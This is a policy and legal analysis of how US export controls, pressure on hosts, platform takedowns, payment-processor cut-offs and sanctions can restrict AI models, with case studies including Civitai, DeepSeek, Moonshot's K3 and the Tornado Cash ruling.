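The order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026 relied on the Commerce Department's export rules rather than IEEPA. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for something. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two powers the letter cited. One lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence where an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

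Neither power fits well. The second concerns particular countries, but the letter covered foreigners from everywhere. The larger problem is that export rules apply when somebody sends or reveals an item to a foreigner. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a Fable user sends a prompt and gets back an answer without seeing the weights or source code. Commerce had said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of software wasn't an export. A bill now before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators think it lacks that power.

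Commerce could respond that distillation lets a foreign lab copy a model's abilities from its outputs, so giving the lab access amounts to handing over the model. According to the Harvard essay, this argument probably wouldn't work, because the rules don't treat showing object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though people can reconstruct source code from it with enough effort.

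Legion, which makes software for lawyers, sued on 23 June. Some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada, and it told the court that losing Fable had done it "immediate, irreparable and existential" harm (Business Standard, *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*). It argued that the order went beyond the export-control law and IEEPA (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026) and that Fable counted as informational material. Commerce ended the licence requirement on 30 June in a letter (quoted in Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Legion then dropped the case (Sawicki, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, 2026).

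No judge ruled on the legal theory behind the order, so the government could try the same thing again, and it might well win. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the law under which courts ordinarily review agency decisions, so a challenger would have to argue mainly that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, expects courts to uphold agencies' export decisions but argues that controls on AI should be narrow.

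The legal theory would be stronger for weights than it was for Fable, because someone who gives a foreign customer a copy of unpublished weights has transferred the technology itself. Commerce could probably require a licence for that transfer. The export rules exclude published weights. If Commerce rewrote that exclusion, as it did for gun files, requiring a licence to publish would bring back all the problems of prior restraint.

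### Asking a host to drop a model, or threatening it

Officials may not need a ban if they can persuade Hugging Face or a cloud company to remove a model voluntarily. They can ask, and can criticise a company that refuses, but they cannot legally use threats to make a private company suppress somebody else's speech.

*Backpage v. Dart* shows that a letter from an official can be enough to count as unlawful coercion. In 2015 Thomas Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, wanted to close the adult section of Backpage, a classified advertising site. He wrote to Visa and Mastercard on official notepaper, demanding that they "cease and desist" from processing payments for the advertisements and mentioning the law on money laundering. Both companies cut Backpage off within days. Dart had no power to regulate either company, but the Seventh Circuit, the appeals court in Chicago, found that the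 letter was a threat and ordered him to stop trying to coerce them.

In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), a unanimous Supreme Court applied the same principle to a regulator with real power. The National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, who supervised insurers in New York, had told Lloyd's executives she would overlook unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court held that this would violate the First Amendment if true. Judges in such cases commonly consider the official's wording and tone, the official's power over the company, whether the company felt threatened, and whether the official mentioned consequences for refusing. Even so, an appeals court ruled in 2025 that the NRA couldn't collect damages from Vullo, because the law hadn't been clear enough when she acted.

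A public advisory that lists security flaws in Chinese models is persuasion. But if an official told Nvidia that the Justice Department would look more kindly on its purchase of Hugging Face if the site took down Kimi, that would be very close to what the NRA alleged. Many real cases fall in between. Two weeks after the order against Anthropic, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and the government approved each customer, as SAN reported. OpenAI agreed to what was formally a request, but it had just seen the order against its competitor.

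This protection has gaps. It depends on the First Amendment, so it may not cover weights if courts decide that they aren't speech. Somebody also has to sue, and a host that depends on official goodwill may prefer to delete the files. Its users would struggle to sue in its place. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, also in 2024, the Supreme Court turned away social media users because they couldn't show that their posts had been removed because of government pressure rather than the platforms' own policies. Members of Congress have even more freedom to apply pressure, since the Constitution generally protects them from lawsuits over their investigations. Cursor, for example, probably couldn't have sued the House committees whose inquiry preceded its promise to look at phasing out Chinese models.

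Courts have been tougher on the government when it openly punishes an AI company for its opinions. In February and March 2026 the administration declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, told federal agencies to stop using its products, and forbade defence contractors to do any business with it, even outside military work. Anthropic had refused to allow unrestricted military use of its models, citing mass surveillance and autonomous armed drones. In August Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that these measures were illegal and called the government's evidence "slim" (*Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, 2026). *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Lin found officials wanted to make an example of a critic, and that the government was expected to fight the decision.

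### Which bans would probably stand

Ordinary purchasing bans can still survive in court after the Anthropic ruling. When Congress barred federal agencies from using Kaspersky's software, the company sued, arguing that Congress had punished it without a trial. It lost on appeal in 2018, when the judges accepted that Congress was protecting government networks. A ban on DeepSeek in federal systems has much the same justification.

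| Measure | Likely legal basis | Prospects in court |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on federal agencies using named models | Purchasing laws | Firm, if officials have evidence of a risk |
| Licence to send unpublished weights to a foreign customer | Export-control law | Fairly firm |
| Ban on buying a Chinese developer's API service | IEEPA and the 2019 order | Probably lawful |
| Order cutting foreigners off from an American API | Export-control law | Doubtful until Congress acts |
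| Ban on downloading or running published weights | IEEPA and the 2019 order | Doubtful, because of the informational-materials exemption |
| Licence to publish weights | A rewritten export rule | Doubtful without deadlines and court review |
| Ban on American hosts and companies offering named weights | A new act of Congress | Could survive, with good evidence of harm |
| Threats to make a host remove a model | None | Unlawful if weights are speech |

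A lasting ban on private use of Chinese weights therefore almost certainly needs a new statute. The statute would be more likely to survive in court if it followed the TikTok act and put the duty on hosts and inference providers rather than on individuals. It should also define the banned models by what they can do or by a demonstrated security flaw, and exempt researchers. Senator Hawley's bill does nearly the reverse, since it would punish individuals for importing Chinese AI technology whether or not a particular model is shown to be dangerous.

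## What can hosts, clouds and app stores do?

A law that puts the duty on hosts is limited by what hosts can do. One company may store K3's weights while others help people find them, run the model for customers or distribute an app built on it. If one company withdraws its service, the other services usually remain available. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma argue in *Untangling AI Openness* that lawmakers go wrong when they treat a model as simply open or closed, because different parties control its components.

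| Service | Who mostly controls it | What users can do if they lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Storing the weights | Hugging Face and ModelScope, plus Civitai for image models | Download from another host, or keep using a copy they have |
| Listing them in search | The same hosts, plus separate catalogues | Follow a direct link or use another catalogue |
| Running the model | Cloud companies and inference providers | Switch provider, rent servers or run it themselves |
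| Distributing an app | Apple and Google, on most phones outside China | Use the website, or another app with the same model |

Open-weight models are stored mainly on Hugging Face. But a small file is easy to store elsewhere, so removing a model from Hugging Face may matter less than removing it from a popular catalogue. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) covers 1,643 applications that use language models with the safeguards removed. Of these, 43% mention Ollama, a free program that installs models from its own catalogue with one command, and only 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face.

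Many companies run models for customers, though far fewer have the equipment to run K3. App distribution is the most concentrated service, but Apple and Google don't control the weights behind an app.

### The removal rules

Hugging Face's content policy forbids sexual material "created without explicit consent", any sexual content involving minors, and unlawful or deceptive content. The company relies heavily on users to report violations. It can delete a file, label it as unsuitable for some audiences, or block downloads but leave the page up. In June 2022 it blocked downloads of the language model GPT-4chan. The YouTuber Yannic Kilcher had trained the model on posts from 4chan's politics board and then used it to post there automatically.

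Hugging Face hasn't always removed models consistently. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reported that a co-founder took down one of several models that imitated the Chinese president's voice. He said that the licence of the underlying software ruled out political uses and that Hugging Face's terms banned impersonation without consent. Models that imitated President Joe Biden's voice stayed up. The difference looked political because China was blocking Hugging Face at the time, but it may only reflect which models people had complained about.

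GitHub mainly holds code. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) found 1,102 GitHub projects that used image models made for harmful purposes, but only six stored the model files. GitHub's rules therefore mostly affect the software around a model, such as the LLaMA downloader it removed after Meta's copyright notice. In March 2021, GitHub took down working attack code for Microsoft's Exchange email server. After security researchers protested, GitHub rewrote its rules to allow such code unless someone is using the site to deliver an ongoing attack. If Hugging Face applied the same rule to weights, it would keep hosting K3.

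Alibaba, which runs the model-sharing site ModelScope, has to follow Chinese law. Wang and colleagues compared the published policies of seven sites that share image models. ModelScope's policy restricts two things that Hugging Face's doesn't, sexualised poses and political misinformation, but it omits graphic violence and illegal drugs, which Hugging Face restricts. The same keyword search found 20 harmful image models on ModelScope and 621 on Hugging Face, but ModelScope may have had fewer to begin with. The study reports no removals from ModelScope.

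Some developers try to use strict filtering on Chinese sites to get stolen copies of their models removed. Wang and colleagues found four developers who had put 107 politically sensitive Chinese phrases into the descriptions of 12 image models. If someone copied a model and its description to a strictly moderated site, the site's filter might delete the copy.

### How many removed models came back

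The best evidence comes from Civitai, the main site for sharing image models. Most of the files in question are LoRAs, small add-ons that adapt a general image model to a particular style or person. People have used LoRAs trained on photographs of celebrities, and of much less famous women, to make sexual images of them without their consent.

Civitai tightened its safety rules on 23 April 2025. The next day, a large batch of its models appeared on CivArchive, a catalogue of models from many sites that publishes no content policy. Wang and colleagues found that 79% of the harmful models they dated to April on CivArchive had arrived on 24 April. The stricter rules did little to stop new harmful uploads to Civitai, which gained 451 harmful models in April and 446 in May.

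In May Civitai went further and banned all models of real people. It cited new laws and pressure from payment companies, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) had flagged 33,804 such models among 221,304 Civitai files. Civitai eventually deleted at least 50,000.

Users had a short warning and organised on the chat service Discord to save the files. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* checked a list of deleted models against an archive site and found more than 5,000 of them, roughly a tenth of the total, on Hugging Face. Volunteers were still uploading more.

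The volunteers had stored the files on Hugging Face under names such as "LORA" or "Test model", so a search there for a celebrity's name wouldn't find them. A separate archive site let users look up a model by its old name, old address or hash (a short code computed from the file's contents), and then gave them the Hugging Face link.

By May 2026 the practice was well established. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of the image-model files to 942 Hugging Face repositories. Four-fifths of these had blank or missing descriptions, which gave users little reason to report them. CivArchive listed 8,318 harmful models, including 997 that had already disappeared from Civitai but were still available.

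The 12% figure is the share of CivArchive's harmful listings that Civitai had removed. It leaves out deleted models that nobody saved, so it isn't the survival rate of deleted models. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) has a similar problem. It covers 1,451 explicit models that people shared on a 4chan board in early 2026. Almost all of the links led to a single archive site, and 63% of the models there had been deleted from their original host at least once. But the researchers counted only links that still worked, so their results exclude models that had vanished for good.

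404 Media's comparison comes closest to a true survival rate because it started from a list of deleted models. But it covered only copies that one archive had indexed, so the true rate is at least a tenth.

How much people use the surviving copies is even less clear. Listings for harmful models on CivArchive show an average of 23,023 downloads, compared with 1,549 on Civitai. These counts may include downloads from before the removals, so they don't show that banned models became more popular. The 4chan links are better evidence of demand, but only from a small and determined group, and casual users may well have given up.

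People also move to other sites when a whole site closes. MrDeepfakes, the best-known site for deepfake pornography, shut down in May 2025. According to *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026), activity then rose on 4chan and another site, while a third site had already begun to grow in March. MrDeepfakes had opened a week after Reddit banned its deepfake forum in 2018.

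### What a more determined host could do

Hugging Face could have made the Civitai files much harder to keep online by comparing its own files with the hashes Civitai had already computed for every model it deleted, and blocking the matches. This would have caught exact copies, which have the same hash. Just 424 accounts had uploaded all the files that Wang and colleagues traced, and two of the repositories held an identical set of 9,982 files. The researchers recommend that sites share hashes of banned models.

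Changing a single byte of a file changes its hash, so a careful uploader could evade the check. It would also miss converted versions like those of K3. 10a Labs found that each language model with its safeguards removed had been repackaged 2.4 times on average, often by someone other than its maker. Hash matching would work best against bulk archives, whose contributors copy thousands of files without altering them.

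A host has more control when it runs the model itself. Hugging Face's Spaces let people use models in a web browser, so the company could block a request before the model produces anything. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) audited the most widely used Spaces and found some evidence of moderation in only 3%. The group also monitored requests to Spaces, including Spaces it had set up, and found that 73% were sexual and 6.7% targeted a minor. Two days later, in a letter published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress, a member asked Hugging Face what it would do about sexual deepfakes of women and children.

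Companies that supply computing to a platform can also withdraw. OctoML generated images on its servers for Civitai's users until December 2023. It ended the relationship days after 404 Media reported that some of the images could be categorised as child pornography, according to Engadget's *Controversial AI image platform Civitai dropped by its cloud computing provider*. Civitai stayed in business, and other inference providers are less selective. Wang and colleagues found 3,928 harmful image models available through one of them, Runware.

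These results apply only partly to K3. A LoRA is usually a few hundred megabytes or less, so a volunteer can save hundreds of them on an ordinary drive. K3 is thousands of times larger, and Hugging Face could easily notice a copy uploaded under a false name. If Hugging Face and the other large American hosts removed K3, an American without a copy would probably have to get it from ModelScope or from a company that had saved it. That would deter hobbyists but not a well-funded group.

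### DeepSeek's app came down, but its weights didn't

Three governments acted against DeepSeek's app in 2025 over privacy. In Italy, the data protection authority asked the company on 28 January what it did with users' data, and the app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the next day. DeepSeek replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. On 30 January the authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data.

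DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app in South Korea on 15 February after reaching an agreement with the country's privacy commission. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website stayed open. The commission later found that DeepSeek had sent users' data, including their prompts, to companies abroad without proper consent. After DeepSeek made changes, the app returned to the stores on 28 April.

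Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek in May to withdraw its app or protect users' data properly. When it did neither, she reported the app to Apple and Google in June as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act. The act requires companies to review such reports, but the decision to remove the app was left to Apple and Google.

None of these actions covered the weights. Someone in Rome or Seoul could still download R1, and running it locally would largely resolve the regulators' complaint. Microsoft also treated the app and the weights differently. It offered R1 on its Azure cloud from January 2025, but its president, Brad Smith, told the US Senate that May that employees weren't allowed to use DeepSeek's app.

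South Korea's action helped users the most, because DeepSeek changed how it handled their data. The commission had leverage because DeepSeek wanted to return to the app stores. The commission would have had much less leverage over a developer that only published weights.

### Making hosts liable

The draft order on hosts that the White House dropped in 2025 went much further. Its text isn't public, but according to a single unnamed source quoted by Axios, it would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they could guarantee the models' security and accept liability for any breach.

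Read literally, the condition would have been a ban, because no company can guarantee that a large model is secure, whichever country it comes from. If officials had instead accepted certain tests and precautions as enough, a host would still have had to decide whether its profit was worth the risk of having to pay for a breach.

Suppose a provider rents out one machine with eight B300 chips to run K3. At Runpod's price of about $72 an hour, the machine brings in roughly $630,000 a year. If a fifth of that is profit, the provider earns about $126,000. A serious data breach in the United States costs around $10 million on average, according to IBM's 2025 estimate. The provider would lose money on K3 if its chance of having to pay for such a breach were above

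$126,000 ÷ $10,000,000 ≈ 1.3% a year.

The real threshold would be lower, because the provider could use the same chips for something else. If an American model would earn 90% as much, dropping K3 would cost only $12,600 a year, and the threshold would fall to about 0.13%. If one machine served a hundred customers, the provider could accept a breach risk of only about one in 80,000 per customer.

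Nobody knows the true risk, and a cautious legal department would probably assume it was higher than that. Free hosting would end first, since Hugging Face earns nothing directly from downloads to offset the risk. Providers that sell shared access would stop next. The largest clouds could keep serving a few big customers that agreed to cover any losses, which a bank could afford but a start-up usually couldn't.

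The order's effect would depend largely on what counts as a breach of the model's security. If K3 wrote flawed code and a hacker used the flaw a year later, the customer might blame the host, and the host might blame the engineer who approved the code. If the order covered more of these cases, fewer companies would host Chinese models.

Liability of this kind would give hosts a reason to avoid Chinese models but not necessarily dangerous ones. A provider could replace K3 with a less secure American model and face no new liability. A rule that covered every model and excused hosts that tested carefully would improve security more, though it would do less to reduce China's market share.

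The order might also have run into legal trouble. A president can't normally create a new right to sue by executive order, so the government would probably have had to rely on its contracts or the Commerce Department's supply-chain powers. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from many lawsuits over material other people post, though courts haven't settled whether it covers model weights.

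The idea of a hosting order could come back. The White House's August 2026 framework for testing AI models is voluntary, and according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, it says that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after release. But the framework doesn't settle what the government will do about Chinese models, and Axios lists a hosting order among the tools the government could still use.

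### Large models need a host more than small ones do

Cutting off hosted services has little effect on small models. According to the Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese*, laptops due in late 2026 will be able to run models of about 120 billion parameters. That is far more than most users need. Of the language models with safeguards removed that 10a Labs counted, 41% had 3 to 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on many existing laptops.

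K3 has more than 20 times as many parameters as the largest model those new laptops can run. If an inference provider drops K3, its customers can switch to Moonshot's own API or to another provider abroad. They can also rent bare servers and load the weights themselves, which takes more skill but is routine for a technology company.

Renting servers is the hardest of these to stop. Cloud companies don't normally inspect what customers run on rented machines, and a hospital or a bank wouldn't want them to. If the draft order had counted server rental as hosting, cloud companies would have had to start inspecting, or at least make customers promise not to run Chinese models. If the order had left rental out, companies with good engineers could have kept running the models much as before, while everyone else lost access.

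Host liability would therefore work best against the largest models, which are also the most capable. But size is a temporary obstacle to self-hosting, because more efficient designs such as GLM-5.4's bring strong models closer to running on equipment people can own.

### Objections

Removing models can damage research. If a host deletes a model used in a published experiment, other scientists may be unable to repeat the experiment. Research on abuse also depends on records of what hosts delete. 404 Media could trace the Civitai files only because two researchers at the University of Zurich had saved the deleted models' names, addresses and hashes. A host can avoid much of this harm by keeping the page and the hash and giving the file only to approved researchers. This approach would suit a language model that is good at hacking, but not a model that makes sexual images of children.

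Hosting can also move abroad. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* asks how an American ban would treat a Chinese model that a US start-up has improved, or a derivative hosted in Europe. An American host could delete both, but a European host would not have to. When China blocked Hugging Face, Chinese developers turned to mirrors and to ModelScope. Americans could similarly turn to mirrors and foreign hosts, though a regulated company would be less willing to get its software from a site its own government had warned about.

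The hardest objection is that private companies would decide what lawful material people can use. When Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* examined the Civitai files, neither the United States nor Britain had explicitly banned distributing tools for making sexual deepfakes. Few people would object to a host removing such tools anyway, but Civitai's ban also removed two models of Vladimir Putin, which someone might have wanted for satire.

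Hosts also make mistakes under pressure. In October 2020 GitHub removed youtube-dl, a program for downloading videos, after a complaint from the American record industry. Journalists and archivists were among its users. GitHub restored it the next month, promised that technical and legal experts would review similar complaints, and set aside $1 million to help developers defend themselves. Model hosts could adopt similar reviews without waiting for a law. These reviews would matter most for models like K3 that have many lawful uses but that only a few companies can serve.

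## What can payment companies and financial sanctions do?

Nobody pays to download K3 from Hugging Face, so card companies have no transaction to refuse. Card companies could refuse payments for services, such as a Hugging Face subscription or access to Moonshot's API. An American start-up that uses K3 through the inference provider Fireworks pays Fireworks, so closing Moonshot's accounts wouldn't by itself interrupt the start-up's service.

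Payment companies can influence which free files a site offers if the site depends on card payments for income. They did so in 2025 with Civitai, a site for image models. Its downloads are free, but it sells memberships and Buzz, a currency people spend to generate images on the site.

### How Civitai lost its card payments

In January 2025, payment processors told Civitai to remove all sexual content or lose the ability to take payments, according to Civitai (2025). Civitai tried to satisfy them with narrower rules. In April it banned depictions of incest, self-harm, guns pointed at people and several fetishes, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. It also stopped people from earning money from the likenesses of real people and made that material harder to find.

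The April rules weren't enough to keep Civitai's card processor. On 20 May the company announced that the processor would stop serving it on the 23rd, after which users wouldn't be able to buy Buzz or renew a membership. The processor left a day early. Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) explains that the company had needed the rules just to open talks with processors that specialise in risky businesses, but that its existing processor still wasn't comfortable with the site.

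Civitai banned models of real people on 22 May. Its *Policy Update* (2025) says the company had to do so that week to continue its talks with specialist payment processors. The ban went far beyond sexual deepfakes, and users could no longer post even an innocent picture of Indiana Jones, because it would look like Harrison Ford.

Civitai had expected to take cards again in June. Instead it spent the summer selling Buzz through gift cards and experimenting with cryptocurrency. The number of Buzz buyers fell 53%, from 29,500 in April to 13,800 in September. The loss of card payments probably explains most of this, but Civitai had also urged users to stock up on Buzz before the cut-off, and the new content rules may have driven some away.

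Civitai Green had been a filtered view of Civitai's main site. In October, Civitai made it a separate site without sexual content, where customers could pay by card through Stripe. The main site kept its sexual content but did not accept ordinary card payments, and its users could no longer spend free credits on sexual images.

Payment processors got Civitai to delete tens of thousands of free models of real people, but they didn't shut it down or get it to remove sexual content. Civitai deleted the models to protect its paid business, but five months later it still couldn't accept card payments on its main site.

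### Copies that payment companies couldn't reach

By then many people had the files. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found that the Civitai models labelled as celebrities had almost 15 million downloads in total. Of the 100 most popular, 97 depicted identifiable women.

Users had begun saving models in early May, as soon as Civitai blamed payment processors for the coming changes, and some shared a program that copied models to Hugging Face in batches, 404 Media reported. Civitai had also sold members private storage called Vault, and advertised that models kept there would stay available to them even after the site deleted them, according to *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023). When members couldn't renew by card, Civitai let them use Vault for 60 days after their membership lapsed, up from 30.

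Some people make harmful image models for money. Wang and colleagues traced 668 models on three sites to one operation that made models to order and had completed 914 commissions. A payment company could disrupt that business if it could identify the accounts. But much of the activity involves no payment. Cui and colleagues collected 24,105 sexual fakes of real people from a 4chan board in 41 days. Volunteers make them on request, and the most active had posted 780. Wan, Alibaba's open-weight video model, generated about two-thirds of the videos in the collection.

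Pressure from payment companies can affect free and paid material differently. In July 2025 the games shop itch.io hid all its adult games from search because of such pressure. About a week later it began listing the free ones again while it continued to negotiate over the rest.

### What payment cut-offs did in other trades

The best evidence comes from sellers of counterfeit software and unlicensed medicines. When a customer pays by card, the seller's bank collects the money from the customer's bank through a network such as Visa. The seller's bank must cover refunds if the seller disappears, so it commonly holds back a tenth of a risky seller's revenue for three to six months. A seller can replace a blocked web address in minutes for a few dollars, but finding a new bank can take weeks. The seller may also lose the money the old bank was holding, which could exceed $1 million.

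In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) studied 40 sales networks, 25 for medicines and 15 for software. Over about two years they tried to place 676 orders, of which 429 went through, and used the card records to identify the sellers' banks. They also obtained data on roughly 170 complaints by brand owners about particular accounts. Whenever an account went out of use, the researchers checked what happened to the next orders they placed with the same seller.

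| Next orders from the seller | Accounts without a complaint (185) | Accounts with a complaint (48) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| Never succeeded again | 18% | 21% |

Complaints usually made a seller change banks. In these figures, which cover only accounts that had closed, they made much less difference to whether the seller stopped taking cards altogether. The difference was larger for software, where no further purchase succeeded after 6 of the 16 account closures that followed a complaint, compared with 8 of the 44 that did not. There was no such effect for medicines (4 of 32, compared with 26 of 141).

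The numbers are small, but McCoy and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the difference. One large software company pursued every seller and then each new account the seller opened, so banks had no reason to accept the business. Members of Russian-language forums wrote that the trade was finished. Two sellers survived by dropping that company's products and continuing to pirate other companies' software. Sellers of medicines disguised their sales as cosmetics or groceries, or demanded identity documents to keep out investigators, which also put off real customers.

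Researchers tried something similar with "booters", websites that knock a target offline for a fee by flooding it with traffic. For *Stress Testing the Booters* (2015), they tracked 23 that relied on PayPal and reported their accounts to the company. Before the reports, 70–80% could take PayPal on a given day. The share fell to about 50% within a day or two and later fluctuated between 10% and 30%. Seven booters closed, and most of the others turned to Bitcoin or another alternative. Many kept opening new PayPal accounts even though PayPal kept freezing their money, which suggests that few customers wanted to pay any other way.

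The booter trade survived, however. PayPal closed booters' accounts again in 2017, and their revenue fell sharply before they moved to cryptocurrency, according to *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025). Police have been shutting booters down for most of the time since then.

Moonshot's API is in some ways more vulnerable to a payment cut-off than a booter is. Its business customers need invoices and have other models to choose from, so few of them would pay in Bitcoin to keep using K3. But Moonshot can take payments inside China, where Alipay and WeChat Pay don't depend on Visa. When Visa and Mastercard left Russia in 2022, Russian cards kept working inside the country because a national system processed the payments. If card companies cut Moonshot off, it would therefore lose mainly foreign customers, and the larger ones could still pay by bank transfer unless the banks refused too.

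None of this evidence applies to someone who runs a free copy of a model, because the sellers in these studies needed a new payment from every customer.

### What blocking sanctions would forbid

A payment company decides for itself whether to drop a customer, who can then look for another provider, but blocking sanctions bind every American bank and company at once. Once the US Treasury adds a party to its sanctions list, US persons must freeze any of the party's property they hold, and may not supply it with money, goods or services, or receive any from it, without a licence. US persons include citizens and permanent residents anywhere in the world, American companies and their foreign branches, and anyone in the United States. The freeze also covers companies in which listed parties own at least half.

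Casey and colleagues report that presidents first used IEEPA, the emergency-powers act behind most sanctions, mainly against foreign states but have increasingly used it against individuals and groups, including hackers. They also found that emergencies under the act often last nearly a decade, so a listing could easily outlast several generations of models. A separate law, signed in January 2023, provides for sanctions on foreigners involved in significant theft of American trade secrets. It is unclear whether distillation would count as such theft, because the copier learns from answers the American company sells to its customers.

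If the Treasury put Moonshot on its sanctions list, American customers would have to stop paying for its API, and Stripe, Visa and American cloud companies would have to stop serving it. Goldman Sachs couldn't work on its share listing. Foreign banks would probably be cautious too, because they need American banks to handle dollars and the Treasury can sanction foreigners who substantially help a sanctioned company. The Entity List, by contrast, only restricts what others may supply to a company.

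Hugging Face would be affected too, because storing files for Moonshot is a service. It would probably have to close Moonshot's account, and Moonshot would then have to publish its next model on ModelScope or another site outside the United States. Anyone could then copy the weights back to Hugging Face. Whether Hugging Face could lawfully keep them depends on whether hosting a free copy that someone else uploaded still counts as dealing with Moonshot.

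### Free weights and the Tornado Cash ruling

Sanctions orders normally forbid receiving goods from a listed party, even if the goods are free. The Treasury could argue that someone who downloads K3 from Moonshot's official page has received something from Moonshot. The user could answer that IEEPA exempts informational materials, though no court has decided whether weights qualify. Someone who downloaded K3 before the listing, or got it from another user, would be in a stronger position, because Moonshot neither supplies nor receives anything when that person runs the model.

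A licence could weaken that position. If it required a large inference provider to pay the developer or ask for its approval, the provider couldn't lawfully do either once the developer was on a sanctions list, and might have to stop serving the model. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which requires little more than keeping a copyright notice, so people who use R1 don't need to deal with DeepSeek again.

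The closest precedent involves Tornado Cash, a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain that hide where cryptocurrency came from. Users pay coins into a shared pool and later withdraw the same amount to a new address, so outsiders can't easily connect the deposit to the withdrawal. In 2020 the developers gave up their ability to change or delete the main programs. The Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022, saying that North Korean hackers and other criminals had used it to launder money.

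Six users sued, and the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled in their favour in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* on 26 November 2024. IEEPA lets the government block property in which a foreigner has an interest. The court held that the unchangeable programs weren't property, because nobody could own them or keep anyone else from using them. The Treasury had argued that they were at least contracts or services, which its rules count as property. The court disagreed, because a contract needs a second party and the programs were tools, with no person performing a service. It noted that North Korean hackers could still use them despite the sanctions, and said updating the law was up to Congress. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

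A released copy of K3 resembles those programs in that Moonshot can't change it, delete it or stop anyone from running it. But Moonshot still claims legal rights in the weights and sets licence terms, so a court might find that it has kept an interest in them. It's also unsettled whether anyone can hold copyright in weights, since a computer produces them by automatic training. The ruling therefore helps K3's users but doesn't settle their case, and it doesn't bind courts in California or New York. It gives almost no help to customers of Moonshot's API, because the company still controls that service.

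Companies may act before a court rules. Soon after the Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in 2022, GitHub took down its source code and suspended its developers' accounts. That September, the Treasury said Americans could copy, publish and discuss the code, and GitHub restored it in read-only form. If the Treasury sanctioned Moonshot without similar guidance, Hugging Face and the inference providers would probably drop K3 within days, even if the law turned out not to require it.

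The effect on cooperation between developers could last longer. In October 2024 the managers of Linux, the free operating system, removed about a dozen Russians from the list of people responsible for parts of its code, citing legal compliance, but kept the code these people had written. Americans might similarly keep using Chinese weights but stop reporting faults to the developers or working with them on improvements.

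### The threats of July 2026

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on Fox Business on 21 July 2026 that the United States could sanction foreign developers that stole from American companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026). The next day, the White House accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model. In Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic*, the publication's technology editor objected that you "can't stop software at the border" and should strengthen your own defences instead.

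China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation in a statement translated by CSET as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. It said that the United States had no evidence and no legal basis, that American companies had distilled Chinese models, and that nearly 200 American start-ups had asked Washington not to cut them off. It promised to take "all measures necessary" if the United States substantially harmed China's interests. China's legal means of doing so include a 2021 law that lets a Chinese company sue firms that carry out foreign sanctions against it, so an international bank with business in both countries could face a penalty whichever side it obeyed.

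Bessent's threat didn't stop Moonshot from publishing K3's weights six days after his interview, and it may have given the company a reason not to delay. By early December the Treasury had imposed no blocking sanctions over distillation on Moonshot or any other Chinese developer of open-weight models.

Semafor's *US could sanction top Chinese AI models* (2026) reported that the US and China had AI talks planned for September. Sanctions would have put those talks at risk. The threat of sanctions may also be more useful to Washington than imposing them, since it can discourage American companies from signing contracts with Moonshot without provoking retaliation. But the threat will discourage them less if the US never acts on it.

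### Who decides what payment companies refuse

Civitai complained that private companies had banned legal material without a hearing. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that a second site, Tensor.Art, restricted pornographic and celebrity models at about the same time for the same reason. It calls payment processors the "ultimate arbiter" of what people can easily find online. The argument predates AI. Visa and Mastercard stopped handling payments to Pornhub in 2020, and the American Civil Liberties Union later asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Mastercard over its treatment of sex workers, according to 404 Media. Critics say such refusals push people who do legal work towards services that take a much larger cut.

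Payment companies can fairly reply that they bear some of the cost when a seller breaks the law or customers demand refunds, and that few people would want to force them to serve a site known for sexual deepfakes. In this case they also acted when the law had not, and the women depicted had no quick way to get the models removed.

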